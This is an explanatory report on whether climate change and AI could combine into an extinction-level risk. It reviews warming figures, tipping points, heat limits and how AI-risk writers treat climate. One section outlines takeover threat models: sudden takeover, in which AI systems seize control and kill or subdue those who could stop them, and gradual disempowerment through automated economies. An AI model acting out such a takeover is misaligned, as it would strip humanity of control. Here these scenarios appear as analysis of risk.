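# Climate change and AI as a combined extinction risk: the proposed mechanisms and the evidence

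## Risk terms and climate figures used in the argument

Some writers on global risk argue that climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could together cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. In their view, each danger makes the other harder to survive, so estimating the two separately understates the total risk.

The claim covers three mechanisms. First, AI may change the climate. Data centres use electricity, some of it from fossil fuels, and economic growth from AI could raise emissions further, though AI could also lower emissions by speeding up the move to clean energy. Second, an economy run largely by AI systems may degrade the environment, because machines can work in heat and air that would kill people and don't need farmland. Third, AI disruption and climate stress may together weaken societies until they collapse under a shock that a healthy society would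 absorb. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis of accumulative AI risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society before such a shock, is an example of the third mechanism.

Each mechanism requires different measurements. How much AI's emissions heat the planet depends on the warming that each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) causes. The effect of an AI-run economy on the Earth's heat balance depends on radiative forcing and climate sensitivity, and the strain on societies depends on how warm the world gets and how fast. Discussing any of these mechanisms also requires agreed terms for the outcome, since much of the disagreement over the claim comes from people using one word for different disasters.

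### Extinction, catastrophe and collapse

Extinction is the death of every human being. A few thousand survivors on one island are enough to make the word wrong.

Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses it for extinction and for any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. Millions of people could survive such a collapse.

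A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not recovery follows. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) suggest the death of 10% of the population as a rough benchmark, which is more than 800 million people out of the little over eight billion now alive. Societal collapse is the breakdown of states, markets and supply systems over a wide area, with large loss of life. It may be limited to one region and may kill far fewer than 10% of humanity.

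A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely but cannot cause one by itself. Its size is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a world with the factor minus the chance in an otherwise similar world without it. In an invented example, if the chance from all causes this century is 10% with warming below 2°C and 10.5% with warming of 3°C, the extra warming adds half a percentage point of risk. This could be true even if no plausible amount of heat could kill everyone, because the warming could lead to a war or pandemic that would not otherwise have happened. A polycrisis is a set of interacting crises whose total harm exceeds the sum of the harms they would cause separately.

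A famine that killed a billion people, about 12% of humanity, would be a global catastrophe but not extinction, since more than seven billion people would survive. It would also be a societal collapse if enough governments and trading systems failed, and an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never recover. It might still be a serious risk factor if starving states went to war with nuclear weapons or dropped their controls on dangerous technology. A writer who warns that climate change and AI may end in catastrophe therefore does not necessarily disagree with one who says they will not wipe out humanity.

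Some researchers do not accept Ord's vocabulary. In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) argue that it is a mistake to ask whether climate change is an existential risk, because risk is a matter of likelihood, not a yes or no, and because climate change is a set of scattered impacts on populations with very different vulnerabilities. They also find "our potential" too vague to define anything, since it depends on what one hopes humanity will become. They would rather treat extinction risk and collapse risk separately and ask how much climate change adds to each in a given scenario. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the phrase "existential risk" for similar reasons.

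The complaint about vagueness is reasonable for borderline cases, such as a comfortable world that never advances again. It is much weaker for a collapse with no recovery, which almost any view of human potential would count as a loss. Beard and Kemp prefer to ask what climate change contributes to the total risk, and Ord's idea of a risk factor addresses nearly the same question. The two sides disagree less about how to calculate the risk than about whether one word should cover both extinction and lasting ruin.

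### Warming so far and warming by 2100

Climate scientists measure warming against the average temperature of 1850–1900. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C above that baseline. The agency's figures for the previous three years were 1.46°C, 1.55°C and 1.43°C, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Erderwärmung 2026 erneut dicht an 1,5-Grad* (2026). Annual figures vary partly because of natural swings in the tropical Pacific. The year 2026 began under La Niña, the cool phase, which typically lowers the global average by 0.1 to 0.2°C, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026). El Niño, the warm phase, has since begun and should raise the year's final figure.

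The trend is a better guide for calculations than any one year. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) separate human-induced warming from natural variation and estimate it at 1.37°C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C. Their observed figure, 1.39°C, is slightly below WMO's, but the difference is well within the 0.13°C margin of error. Human-induced warming is growing by 0.27°C per decade, and at that pace it will pass 1.5°C around 2030. Forster and colleagues attribute this rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and a fall in aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel that reflect sunlight and so hide part of the warming.

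The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report is the standard source for projections of warming under current policies. The October 2026 edition projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100, with further warming after that, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The 2100 figure would be 2.6°C if countries fully carried out their climate pledges and kept up similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. Even on the report's most ambitious path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century.

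These projections change from year to year, sometimes for reasons other than changes in emissions. UNEP's current-policy figure was 3.1°C in 2024 and 2.8°C in 2025. The abstract of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes of method. The pledge figure then rose from 2.3–2.5°C in the 2025 edition to 2.6°C in 2026. A co-author of the report, quoted in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), attributed the increase to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. An effect of 0.1°C is therefore no larger than the adjustments UNEP makes between editions.

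The 2.8°C projection also assumes that warming slows. Getting from 1.37°C in 2025 to 2.8°C in 2100 takes an average of 0.19°C per decade, well below the present rate of 0.27°C, which would bring the world to about 3.4°C if it continued. Some slowing is plausible, because part of the present rate comes from the clean-up of aerosol pollution, which will add less warming once little pollution is left to remove. GeekWeek's *ONZ bije na alarm. Ziemia osiągnie punkt bez powrotu w tym stuleciu* (2026), a Polish news article on the UNEP report, gives a 10% risk of more than 3.4°C. That figure deserves less weight than the central ones because the article puts it directly after the current-policy projection without tying it to a scenario.

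The harm caused by warming does not depend on temperature alone. Beard and Kemp argue that 3°C could be entirely manageable in a world with adaptive technology, trusted institutions and close cooperation between states, but catastrophic in one with widespread conflict, deep inequality and mass-produced autonomous weapons. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that early research on catastrophic risk focused on hazards and neglected vulnerability, meaning how the global system responds when a hazard strikes. The claim that AI and climate change are worse together rests on this distinction, since AI could change the vulnerability without changing the temperature.

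### From emissions to degrees

Warming rises almost in proportion to total CO2 emissions. Forster and colleagues use a median of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, which this report calls warming per tonne. The relation is nearly linear because two effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and forests also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne emitted. The timing of emissions therefore matters little, and multiplying a quantity of CO2 by warming per tonne estimates the warming it causes. A source that emits a billion tonnes a year for fifty years adds about 0.02°C.

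The world emits about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, which works out to 0.19°C of warming per decade. Methane, other gases and declining aerosols account for the rest of the 0.27°C. The Mail & Guardian reports a UNEP rule of thumb that five years of CO2 emissions at current levels, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. The calculation used here gives 0.09°C for the same amount.

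The slope is uncertain. Forster and colleagues express this as a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that the world can still emit before it reaches a given temperature. For an even chance of staying below 2°C, the world can emit 1,050 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or 25 years of emissions at the current rate. For a 90% chance, it can emit only 600 billion tonnes, or about 14 years. The straight line is also less reliable for predicting how much the world would cool if people removed very large amounts of CO2 from the air, and it does not apply to causes of warming other than CO2.

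For those other causes the common currency is radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance measured in watts per square metre. If the planet takes in more energy than it sends back to space, it warms until the two match again. Human activity since 1750 has added 3.10 watts per square metre, by the estimate of Forster and colleagues. CO2 accounts for 2.37 and methane for 0.57, while aerosols subtract 0.96. Forcing from CO2 grows with the logarithm of its concentration, which now stands 53% above its level in 1750, so the forcing from a full doubling follows:

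2.37 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.53 ≈ 3.9 watts per square metre.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide, after the oceans have had centuries to warm in response. The best estimate is about 3°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, concluded in its 2021 assessment that the value is probably between 2.5 and 4°C and very probably between 2 and 5°C, which leaves roughly a one-in-twenty chance of more than 5°C. The range extends further above the best estimate than below it because sensitivity equals the forcing from the doubling, 3.9 watts per square metre, divided by the extra energy that the planet radiates to space for each degree it warms. If that extra energy is 1.3 watts per square metre, sensitivity is 3°C. If it is 0.52 lower, sensitivity rises to 5°C, but if it is 0.52 higher, sensitivity falls only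 to 2.1°C.

These two numbers can be used to convert any lasting forcing into degrees of warming. Each additional watt per square metre eventually warms the planet by about 0.8°C at the best estimate of sensitivity, or by 1.3°C if sensitivity is 5°C. Today's 3.10 watts, held constant for centuries, would bring about 2.4°C. This is not a forecast, because if CO2 emissions stopped, oceans and land would keep absorbing the gas and the forcing would decline. Sensitivity estimates also don't fully capture tipping points, which are thresholds past which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself.

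Beard and Kemp caution that counts of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports show warming of 3°C and above receiving less attention than its likelihood warrants. Scientists can give rough odds of such warming more confidently than they can describe life at those temperatures.

### Sudden takeover and gradual change

The rate of warming also affects which AI scenarios climate change could contribute to. In a sudden takeover, one or more AI systems gain decisive control within days or months and kill or subdue the people who might have stopped them. The world warms by less than 0.03°C in a year, so climate change could matter only beforehand, for instance by leaving governments too poor or distracted to supervise AI well. Other scenarios are gradual. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. In the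 production web, a scenario by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need humans. If either took thirty years, the world would warm by another 0.8°C at the present rate and pass 2°C on the way, so the same generation would face both the loss of human control and the stress on harvests, coasts and public budgets. The combined argument therefore depends heavily on the gradual scenarios.

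## What writers on AI catastrophe say about climate change

Most people who write about AI catastrophe barely discuss climate change, though it would matter to their scenarios if the combined danger depends on gradual ones. The best-known warning is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published in May 2023. Its signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), a magazine essay on the opposition to AI, names the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them. The words "such as" leave room for other dangers, so the omission of climate change doesn't prove that the signatories think it minor. However, both of the dangers they named can kill on a huge scale within hours or months.

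### Overviews that leave climate out

Several of the main longer works also make their case without climate change. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks (accidents at the firms that build and run AI) and rogue AIs. It calls the race an "environmental/structural" cause, where "environmental" refers to competition between companies and states. The introduction begins with the steep growth of world production and then turns to nuclear weapons, without mentioning the damage that growth did to the natural world.

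Three years later, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) start from nearly the same list in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis published in October: misaligned autonomous systems, harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment. For any of these to end in extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, they write, the harm must spread, people must fail to stop it, and the survivors must fail to recover. They call for a separate argument for each step. Climate stress could plausibly enter late in that chain, by leaving people less able to intervene or rebuild, but it is not one of the four starting points.

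More than 100 experts produce the International AI Safety Report, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The first edition, in January 2025, listed environmental risks among its systemic risks, alongside labour market disruption, market concentration, privacy and copyright. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticised the report for not explaining how its writers drew up the list or whether it was complete. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has no section on the environment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that they narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities to complement bodies with a broader remit, such as a new UN scientific panel.

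That decision does not imply that the environmental harm had shrunk. A data centre's emissions depend on how much electricity it uses and where the electricity comes from, regardless of what its models can do. Environmental harm therefore does not fit easily into the work of experts who organise it around dangerous capabilities.

### Climate as a by-product of AI

When AI researchers do include climate change, they usually treat it as something AI causes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists environmental risk as one of six catastrophic AI risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict. In Chin's pathway, demand for AI leads companies to build power-hungry data centres, some of which run on carbon-intensive energy, and the emissions harm the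 environment.

Chin's chain ends at that harm. The paper's definition of a catastrophic risk gives several million deaths as an example, but Chin assigns no probability or severity to any of the six, so a reader cannot tell how far AI's emissions would have to grow to qualify. The only figure given is that the 200 leading digital companies together produce 0.8% of energy-related emissions, and only part of that comes from AI. Chin also raises the possibility of a polycrisis, but the example, in which an AI race leads to an authoritarian state and then to a cyberattack on autonomous weapons, does not involve climate change.

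For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Environmental harm was one of only five risks to which the panel still gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies adopted pragmatic safeguards. It was not among the five most severe risks without safeguards, so the panel apparently thought that safeguards would reduce it less than they would reduce, say, false information.

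This is weaker support for an extinction argument than it sounds, because a catastrophic outcome here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. The benchmark for a global catastrophe, the death of 10% of the world's people, is about 800 times higher than a million deaths. The panel also gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years, even with safeguards. Those answers imply that the experts expected more than one of the risks, on average, to do so (24 × 5% = 1.2), so either the threshold is low or the panel was very pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

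Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also lists environmental harm from the energy used in AI training among AI's social risks. But her scenario of a collapse in 2040 leaves it out and combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and the loss of rights. She explains that she focused on risks with the potential for significant systemic impact. AI "sustainability assistants" appear in the background of the scenario, managing the use of resources in cities.

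### The ecological writers' case

Writers who come to AI from ecology give the environment far more weight. Jeremy Lent does so most directly in *AI and Ecocivilization*, a 2026 essay series. He argues that investors fund whichever uses of a technology promise the highest returns, so AI will serve extraction even if it could do good if others controlled it. In his view, AI therefore speeds up forces that were already pushing civilization towards a precipice, including climate breakdown and ecological destruction.

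Lent uses the Jevons paradox to answer the argument that AI could help solve the climate crisis, perhaps by making fusion power work. The paradox is the idea that using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total, which happens only if the extra use outweighs the saving. If AI cut the energy needed to make a tonne of steel by 20%, total energy use in steelmaking would rise only if steel output grew by more than 25% as a result. Smaller growth would cancel only part of the saving. Lent makes the sweeping claim, without figures, that virtually every material efficiency improvement studied over fifty years has followed the pattern.

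The paradox also fits Lent's own example of fusion badly, because fusion would replace coal and gas, and running a fusion plant for longer emits no more CO2. Lent could answer that cheap clean power would still lead to more mining and land clearance. That is plausible, but it concerns ecological damage in general, and the climate would still be better off than before.

Steady-state economists, who want the economy to stop growing in physical size, make a related argument. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Dave Rollo calls AI risk the "apex of growth mania". People and their livestock make up 95% of the mass of all mammals, which Rollo attributes largely to human intelligence. A machine more intelligent than people, with its own need for materials and energy, could marginalize humanity in the same way. Critch's production web is a proposed economic mechanism for a similar outcome.

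Rollo never names climate change. He draws on ecology for a motive, the pursuit of growth, and for a precedent, the fate of other species. His case for extinction rests on the familiar argument about losing control of a superior intelligence, which would be equally strong or weak if the climate were stable. He also reports the writer Michael Harvey's hope that resource shortages might stop technology companies before they succeed in merging people with machines, in which case environmental limits would protect people from AI.

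Specialists in climate risk also sometimes leave out AI. The climate chapter of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) treats climate change as a catastrophic risk in its own right. The foundation warns that warming above 3°C could make whole regions uninhabitable, and it attributes the problem to emissions, land use, dependence on fossil fuels and patterns of consumption. It doesn't mention AI as a cause or a remedy. It criticises governments for keeping climate policy separate from biodiversity, energy, food and finance, but doesn't include technology in that list.

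### How the texts compare

| Text | Date | Role of climate change | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement | May 2023 | None | Comparison with pandemics and nuclear war |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2023 | None among the main risks | Four categories, all about the use, building or control of AI |
| Kasirzadeh | 2024 | Analogy; minor result of AI | Emissions as a model for accumulating harms |
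| *International AI Safety Report*, first edition | January 2025 | Result of AI | One of several systemic risks |
| Chin | September 2025 | Result of AI | One of six catastrophic risks, through data centres |
| Bengio and colleagues (second edition) | February 2026 | None | Outside the narrower scope |
| Saeri and colleagues | June 2026 | Result of AI | Environmental harm above 10% even with safeguards, on a low bar |
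| Global Challenges Foundation | 2026 | Separate risk | No mention of AI in the climate chapter |
| Lent | 2026 | Existing crisis that AI makes worse | AI as a climate tool considered and rejected |
| Rollo | 2026 | None by name | Human damage to other species as a precedent |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | October 2026 | None among the main pathways | Four starting points, none environmental |

Slow environmental collapse is a minor theme in this literature. Five of the eleven texts give climate change no role among their main dangers. In the other six, it most often appears as a harm that AI causes, usually through its electricity use. None of the texts works out how climate stress and AI harms might together bring down a weakened society, though that is the most distinctive part of the combined argument. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis leaves room for this mechanism, since it requires a shock to set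 off the final collapse and a run of failed harvests could be one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who in 2022 examined how present-day AI could add to other existential risks, come closer to describing the mechanism than anyone in the table.

Eleven texts are too few to settle the matter, and two of them are by ecological writers, so the selection if anything leans towards the environment. Larger counts show a similar pattern. In *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that pools published classifications of AI risk, environmental harm appears in 38% of the documents, compared with 60% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. It makes up only 4% of the individual risks, which is about average for the database's roughly two dozen subdomains. The environment gets even less attention in news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which used a language model to sort the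 risks in news stories about AI, has 560 items under environmental risks, or 1.2% of the total, against 6.1% for governance risks. Both counts include harms of every size, so they probably overstate the interest in environmental catastrophe.

### The emissions analogy

Kasirzadeh uses climate change mainly to explain how accumulative AI risk could work. She argues against the view, which she attributes to Ord, that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event. To show how harms that are not existential individually could become existential together, she gives the example of greenhouse gases. Each emission seems minor, but the total can change the climate in ways that may be irreversible. She makes the same point about nuclear arsenals, where each new weapon raises the danger slightly.

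The numbers support her on this. A coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year for forty years adds 160 million tonnes. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, that warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. Nobody could detect that change, yet human activity has warmed the world by 1.37°C. So the fact that no single deepfake or data breach threatens civilization does not show that all of them together cannot.

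The comparison is difficult because AI harms, unlike CO2 emissions, have no common unit. Emissions can be added up because one tonne of CO2 is like another and the warming lasts for centuries, so Forster and colleagues can estimate the warming per tonne and a carbon budget. It's unclear how many stolen identities would equal one rigged election, or whether the two even damage the same thing. Some uses of AI also strengthen institutions, for example by catching fraud, whereas every tonne of CO2 adds to the warming.

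Societies also repair themselves. If, for example, new harms arrived at a steady rate and people repaired a fifth of the outstanding damage each year, the damage would level off at five times one year's harm, because yearly repair would then equal yearly harm. It would keep climbing only if harms sped up or repairs slowed down. Kasirzadeh allows for some recovery, and the line in her diagram of accumulating risk zigzags on its way to catastrophe. But she assumes that the overall trend is towards fragility, and the analogy with emissions can't establish that.

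The largest gap in Kasirzadeh's account is that she doesn't estimate the critical threshold for AI's social risks. Without an estimate, nobody can tell whether society is close to a threshold, or whether one exists. She writes that finding it would take risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and continual monitoring, and she leaves that to other work. Her diagram also has no units of time.

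A defender could reply that climate change also has poorly measured thresholds. Scientists know how much warming each tonne of emissions causes much better than they know the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses, let alone a government. I think the reply is correct, but it doesn't help the hypothesis much. The analogy is persuasive for the step from emissions to warming, which is well measured. Her conclusion is about the step from accumulated damage to permanent collapse, which is unproven for climate change too.

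### Third-party costs and shared campaigns

Another reason for pairing the two risks is that both may harm people who had no say in them. Chin classes environmental risk as an externality, meaning a harm that falls on third parties, and compares it with the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that these chemicals could destroy ozone, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out in 1987. Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI makes the same complaint about AI as a whole, telling Dispatches that companies are developing it rapidly without dealing with the externalities, which could grow as large as killing everyone.

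Chin describes biological weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control as "internalized" risks, whose harm stays mostly with those involved. That label looks wrong, because a pandemic or an AI takeover would kill mostly bystanders, and the parallel with climate change is closer than Chin allows. The Delphi panel's answers fit this reading, since the experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and AI developers and governance bodies the most responsible.

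Treating climate change and AI as externalities is useful for policy, since treaties, taxes and liability rules are standard answers to externalities. But the parallel is not evidence that the risks make each other worse. Leaded petrol and the overuse of antibiotics both harmed third parties, and few people would infer that the two were a combined threat. The policy lesson is also weaker for extinction risks because, although a government can tax each tonne of CO2, no court can award damages after an extinction.

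Climate change also gives campaigners a link between AI's present harms and warnings of extinction. Kasirzadeh describes a split between researchers who work on existential risk and those who work on ethical and social harms, and she cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The environment interests both sides because data centres use large amounts of power today and many people already accept that climate change could become catastrophic. According to Dispatches, people join the protest group Stop AI out of concern for creativity, jobs, the environment or the survival of life on Earth, and the group wants to welcome them all.

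Those motives don't appear in the worst cases that Stop AI's leaders describe. When the Dispatches interviewer asked two of them for their greatest fears, one described an economy that breaks down because people have lost the skills to run it, and the other a small elite ruling through technology. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks AI could cause human extinction, mentioned energy in his interview as one of the benefits he hopes powerful AI will bring. This may explain why the environment is more visible in campaigns against AI than in detailed accounts of how AI could destroy humanity. That visibility also makes it easy to treat the measured electricity use of data centres as evidence that AI will cause human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway, and a data centre's emissions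 are evidence only for the first step.

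## Whether warming could kill every human

Warming from data centre emissions would cause human extinction only if it killed people everywhere, including in Iceland and on the Tibetan plateau. Few physical processes could do that. The air could become too hot and humid for people to survive, crops could fail on every continent at once, the oceans could boil away, or warming could feed on itself until one of those things happened. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists climate change, nuclear weapons and AI among the threats people have created, and describes the whole subject as deeply uncertain. The physical limits are easier to study than the probability of reaching them, because scientists can often estimate the temperature at which a process starts without knowing whether the world will get that hot.

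### Heat and humidity beyond what the body survives

In hot weather people lose heat mainly by sweating, and sweat cools the skin only if it evaporates. Physiologists therefore measure dangerous conditions by wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which reflects both heat and humidity. When the wet-bulb temperature reaches about 35°C, the temperature of human skin, the body can no longer lose heat to the air, and even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water would probably die within about six hours. This is why people can survive dry desert air at 45°C but not saturated air at 36°C.

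Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber, who brought this limit into climate research in 2010, calculated that some regions would begin to cross it for long periods at about 7°C of global warming. At 11 to 12°C, these regions would include the places where most people now live. Later findings suggest that the danger starts at lower levels of warming. Weather records from the Persian Gulf and Pakistan already include wet-bulb readings of 35°C that lasted an hour or two. In laboratory trials at Pennsylvania State University, young, healthy volunteers doing light activity began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C in humid air, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in dry heat. Older people are more vulnerable, so heatwaves could kill very large numbers of people well below 7°C of warming.

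Even at 12°C of warming, people could survive at high latitudes and on high ground, where the air is roughly 6.5°C cooler for every thousand metres of altitude. At the present rate, warming would reach 7°C around 2235 and 12°C around 2420.

The chance of much higher warming is small but not negligible. Luke Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023) cites an estimate by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman that greenhouse gases at 700 parts per million would give a roughly 10% chance of passing 6°C, or slightly less with newer figures for climate sensitivity. Kemp dates this to the end of the century, which looks too early. Reaching 6°C at that concentration requires a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, and sensitivity measures eventual warming, so the estimate makes more sense as the chance of 6°C some centuries from now.

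### The loss of farmland everywhere at once

Heat would damage harvests long before it made whole regions unsurvivable. Rice, wheat and maize set fewer grains when the temperature passes about 35°C during flowering, and people can't do heavy farm work in extreme humidity. But hunger alone could cause extinction only if farming failed on every continent and didn't recover before food stores, fishing and indoor growing had failed too.

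The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland for a little over eight billion people, or just under 0.2 hectares each. If 99.99% of that land became useless, the remaining 150,000 hectares could still feed about 800,000 people at present yields. Yields would surely be much lower without fertiliser, fuel and spare parts, but a tenth of present output would still feed about 80,000. Warming would also lengthen the growing season in parts of Canada and Siberia, though thin soils and thawing ground would limit the gain.

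The worst warning about food comes from the Global Systems Institute's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, which gives the global-scale loss of capacity to grow major staple crops as an example of a catastrophic result of passing a tipping point. The passage doesn't include a probability. The most likely cause would be a collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north. The institute expects a collapse to cool northern Europe by 3 to 5°C, warm the Caribbean by 2°C and shift rainfall, with crop failures in Britain and higher grain prices worldwide.

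Those changes would make some fields, such as those in England, too cold to farm and others, such as those in the Caribbean, too hot. Growers elsewhere would still have usable land, though much less of it, so a severe global food crisis is plausible but the simultaneous loss of all farmland is very unlikely. Climate scientists have not agreed on a level of warming at which farming would stop everywhere. Losing only some farmland could still lead to famine or war, but the number of deaths would then depend on how societies responded.

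### A runaway greenhouse

The most extreme idea in this field is that Earth could become like Venus. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain why this would differ in kind from ordinary warming. Today the surface averages about 289 kelvin (16°C), and the planet sends 239 watts per square metre of thermal radiation to space, matching the sunlight it absorbs. If the surface warms, more radiation escapes, which restores the balance.

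In a very hot, wet atmosphere this safety valve stops working. Water vapour becomes so thick that radiation from the ground cannot escape, and only the upper atmosphere radiates to space. Adding heat at the surface evaporates more water but hardly changes the temperature higher up, so the outgoing radiation reaches a limit. One calculation that Goldblatt and Watson cite puts the limit at 290 watts per square metre and a more detailed one at 310. If a planet absorbs more sunlight than that, its oceans evaporate completely and its surface keeps heating until, at about 1,400 kelvin, it radiates at wavelengths that water vapour lets through.

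The threshold therefore depends on how much sunlight Earth absorbs, not on how many degrees it warms. On those figures, Earth would have to absorb 51 to 71 watts per square metre more than it does now (21 to 30%). Goldblatt and Watson expect the slowly brightening sun to push Earth past the threshold in around two billion years. CO2 instead reduces outgoing radiation, so the surface warms until the planet again emits 239 watts. Even a steamy atmosphere can emit more than that, so the planet can still reach a balance. Goldblatt and Watson conclude that adding CO2 probably couldn't cause a full runaway even in principle, but they don't rule it out, because scientists understand clouds in hot, steamy air poorly.

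Goldblatt and other colleagues narrowed the margin a year later by lowering the ceiling to 282 watts. They also found that a steam-filled atmosphere without clouds would absorb 294 watts of sunlight, because steam reflects less than Earth does now. If Earth somehow became a steam planet, it could therefore stay one. They still thought human emissions were probably insufficient to cause that change.

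A moist greenhouse is a milder state, in which water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, sunlight splits it, and the hydrogen escapes to space. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) places the threshold at a surface temperature of 320 kelvin, about 31°C hotter than today. At 3°C of warming per doubling of CO2, reaching it would take more than ten doublings, and CO2 would then make up roughly a third of the air. This estimate is rough because the simulations reached the threshold with a brighter sun, and the climate became more sensitive as it approached the threshold. The exact threshold matters little for human survival, since 31°C of warming would bring lethal heat to nearly everyone long before the planet lost its water.

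Some of the alarm about Earth becoming like Venus comes from the climate scientist James Hansen, who wrote in 2009 that burning all fossil fuels, including tar sands, would make a runaway greenhouse effect "a dead certainty". *Climate Sensitivity, Sea Level, and Atmospheric CO2* (2012), on which Hansen was lead author, distinguishes two meanings of "runaway". The high-end kind would make Earth like Venus, with a surface at several hundred degrees. The low-end kind is warming that sets off feedbacks beyond human control, such as disintegrating ice sheets and melting methane hydrates (ice-like deposits that trap methane). Hansen and his colleagues thought that conceivable human emissions could cause the low-end kind. They also suspected that some climate models crash under very strong warming because their formulas no longer apply.

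According to Kemp, the IPCC reported in 2009 that human activity had virtually no chance of causing a Venus-like runaway. He is unsure whether newer cloud modelling will change that judgement, but he calls a runaway highly unlikely. The December 2025 preprint *Considerations of Earth climate sensitivity based on peculiarities of planetary heat capacity* argues that a runaway is still possible if warming releases carbon from unstable natural stores. That mechanism resembles Hansen's low-end case. More carbon in the air would make the planet hotter but wouldn't by itself get past the radiation ceiling, so the preprint is weak evidence that the oceans could boil.

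### Tipping points and how long they take

Hansen's low-end runaway would consist of tipping points, which are hard to reverse once crossed. The Global Systems Institute rates its confidence that each system can tip under plausible conditions in the coming centuries to millennia, so high confidence doesn't mean that the system will tip, or that it will tip soon.

The table combines the institute's thresholds with timescales from a 2022 assessment led by David Armstrong McKay. The ranges for Antarctica come from the 2023 edition of the institute's report.

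| System | Warming at which it may tip | Time to unfold | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | About 1.2°C, already passed | About 10 years | Lost fisheries and livelihoods for hundreds of millions |
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8–3.4°C | 1,000–10,000 years | Up to 7 metres of sea-level rise |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1–3°C | About 2,000 years | 3–5 metres of sea-level rise |
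| Amazon rainforest | 1.5–2°C, with deforestation | About 100 years | Harm to more than 100 million people |
| AMOC | Around 2°C, possibly less | About 50 years | Colder northern Europe, shifted rainfall |
| Marine basins of East Antarctica | 2–6°C | About 2,000 years | Further sea-level rise |
| Rest of East Antarctica | 6–10°C | 10,000 years or more | Up to 34 metres of sea-level rise |

The world is likely to cross several of these thresholds this century. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, a summary of the same research, puts the likely thresholds for land permafrost and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets at around 1.5°C, and those for mountain glaciers, boreal forests and the AMOC at around 2°C. Warming passes 1.5°C even on the UN's most ambitious path. An ice sheet may survive a brief overshoot because ice responds slowly, but coral reefs can die in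 a few hot years.

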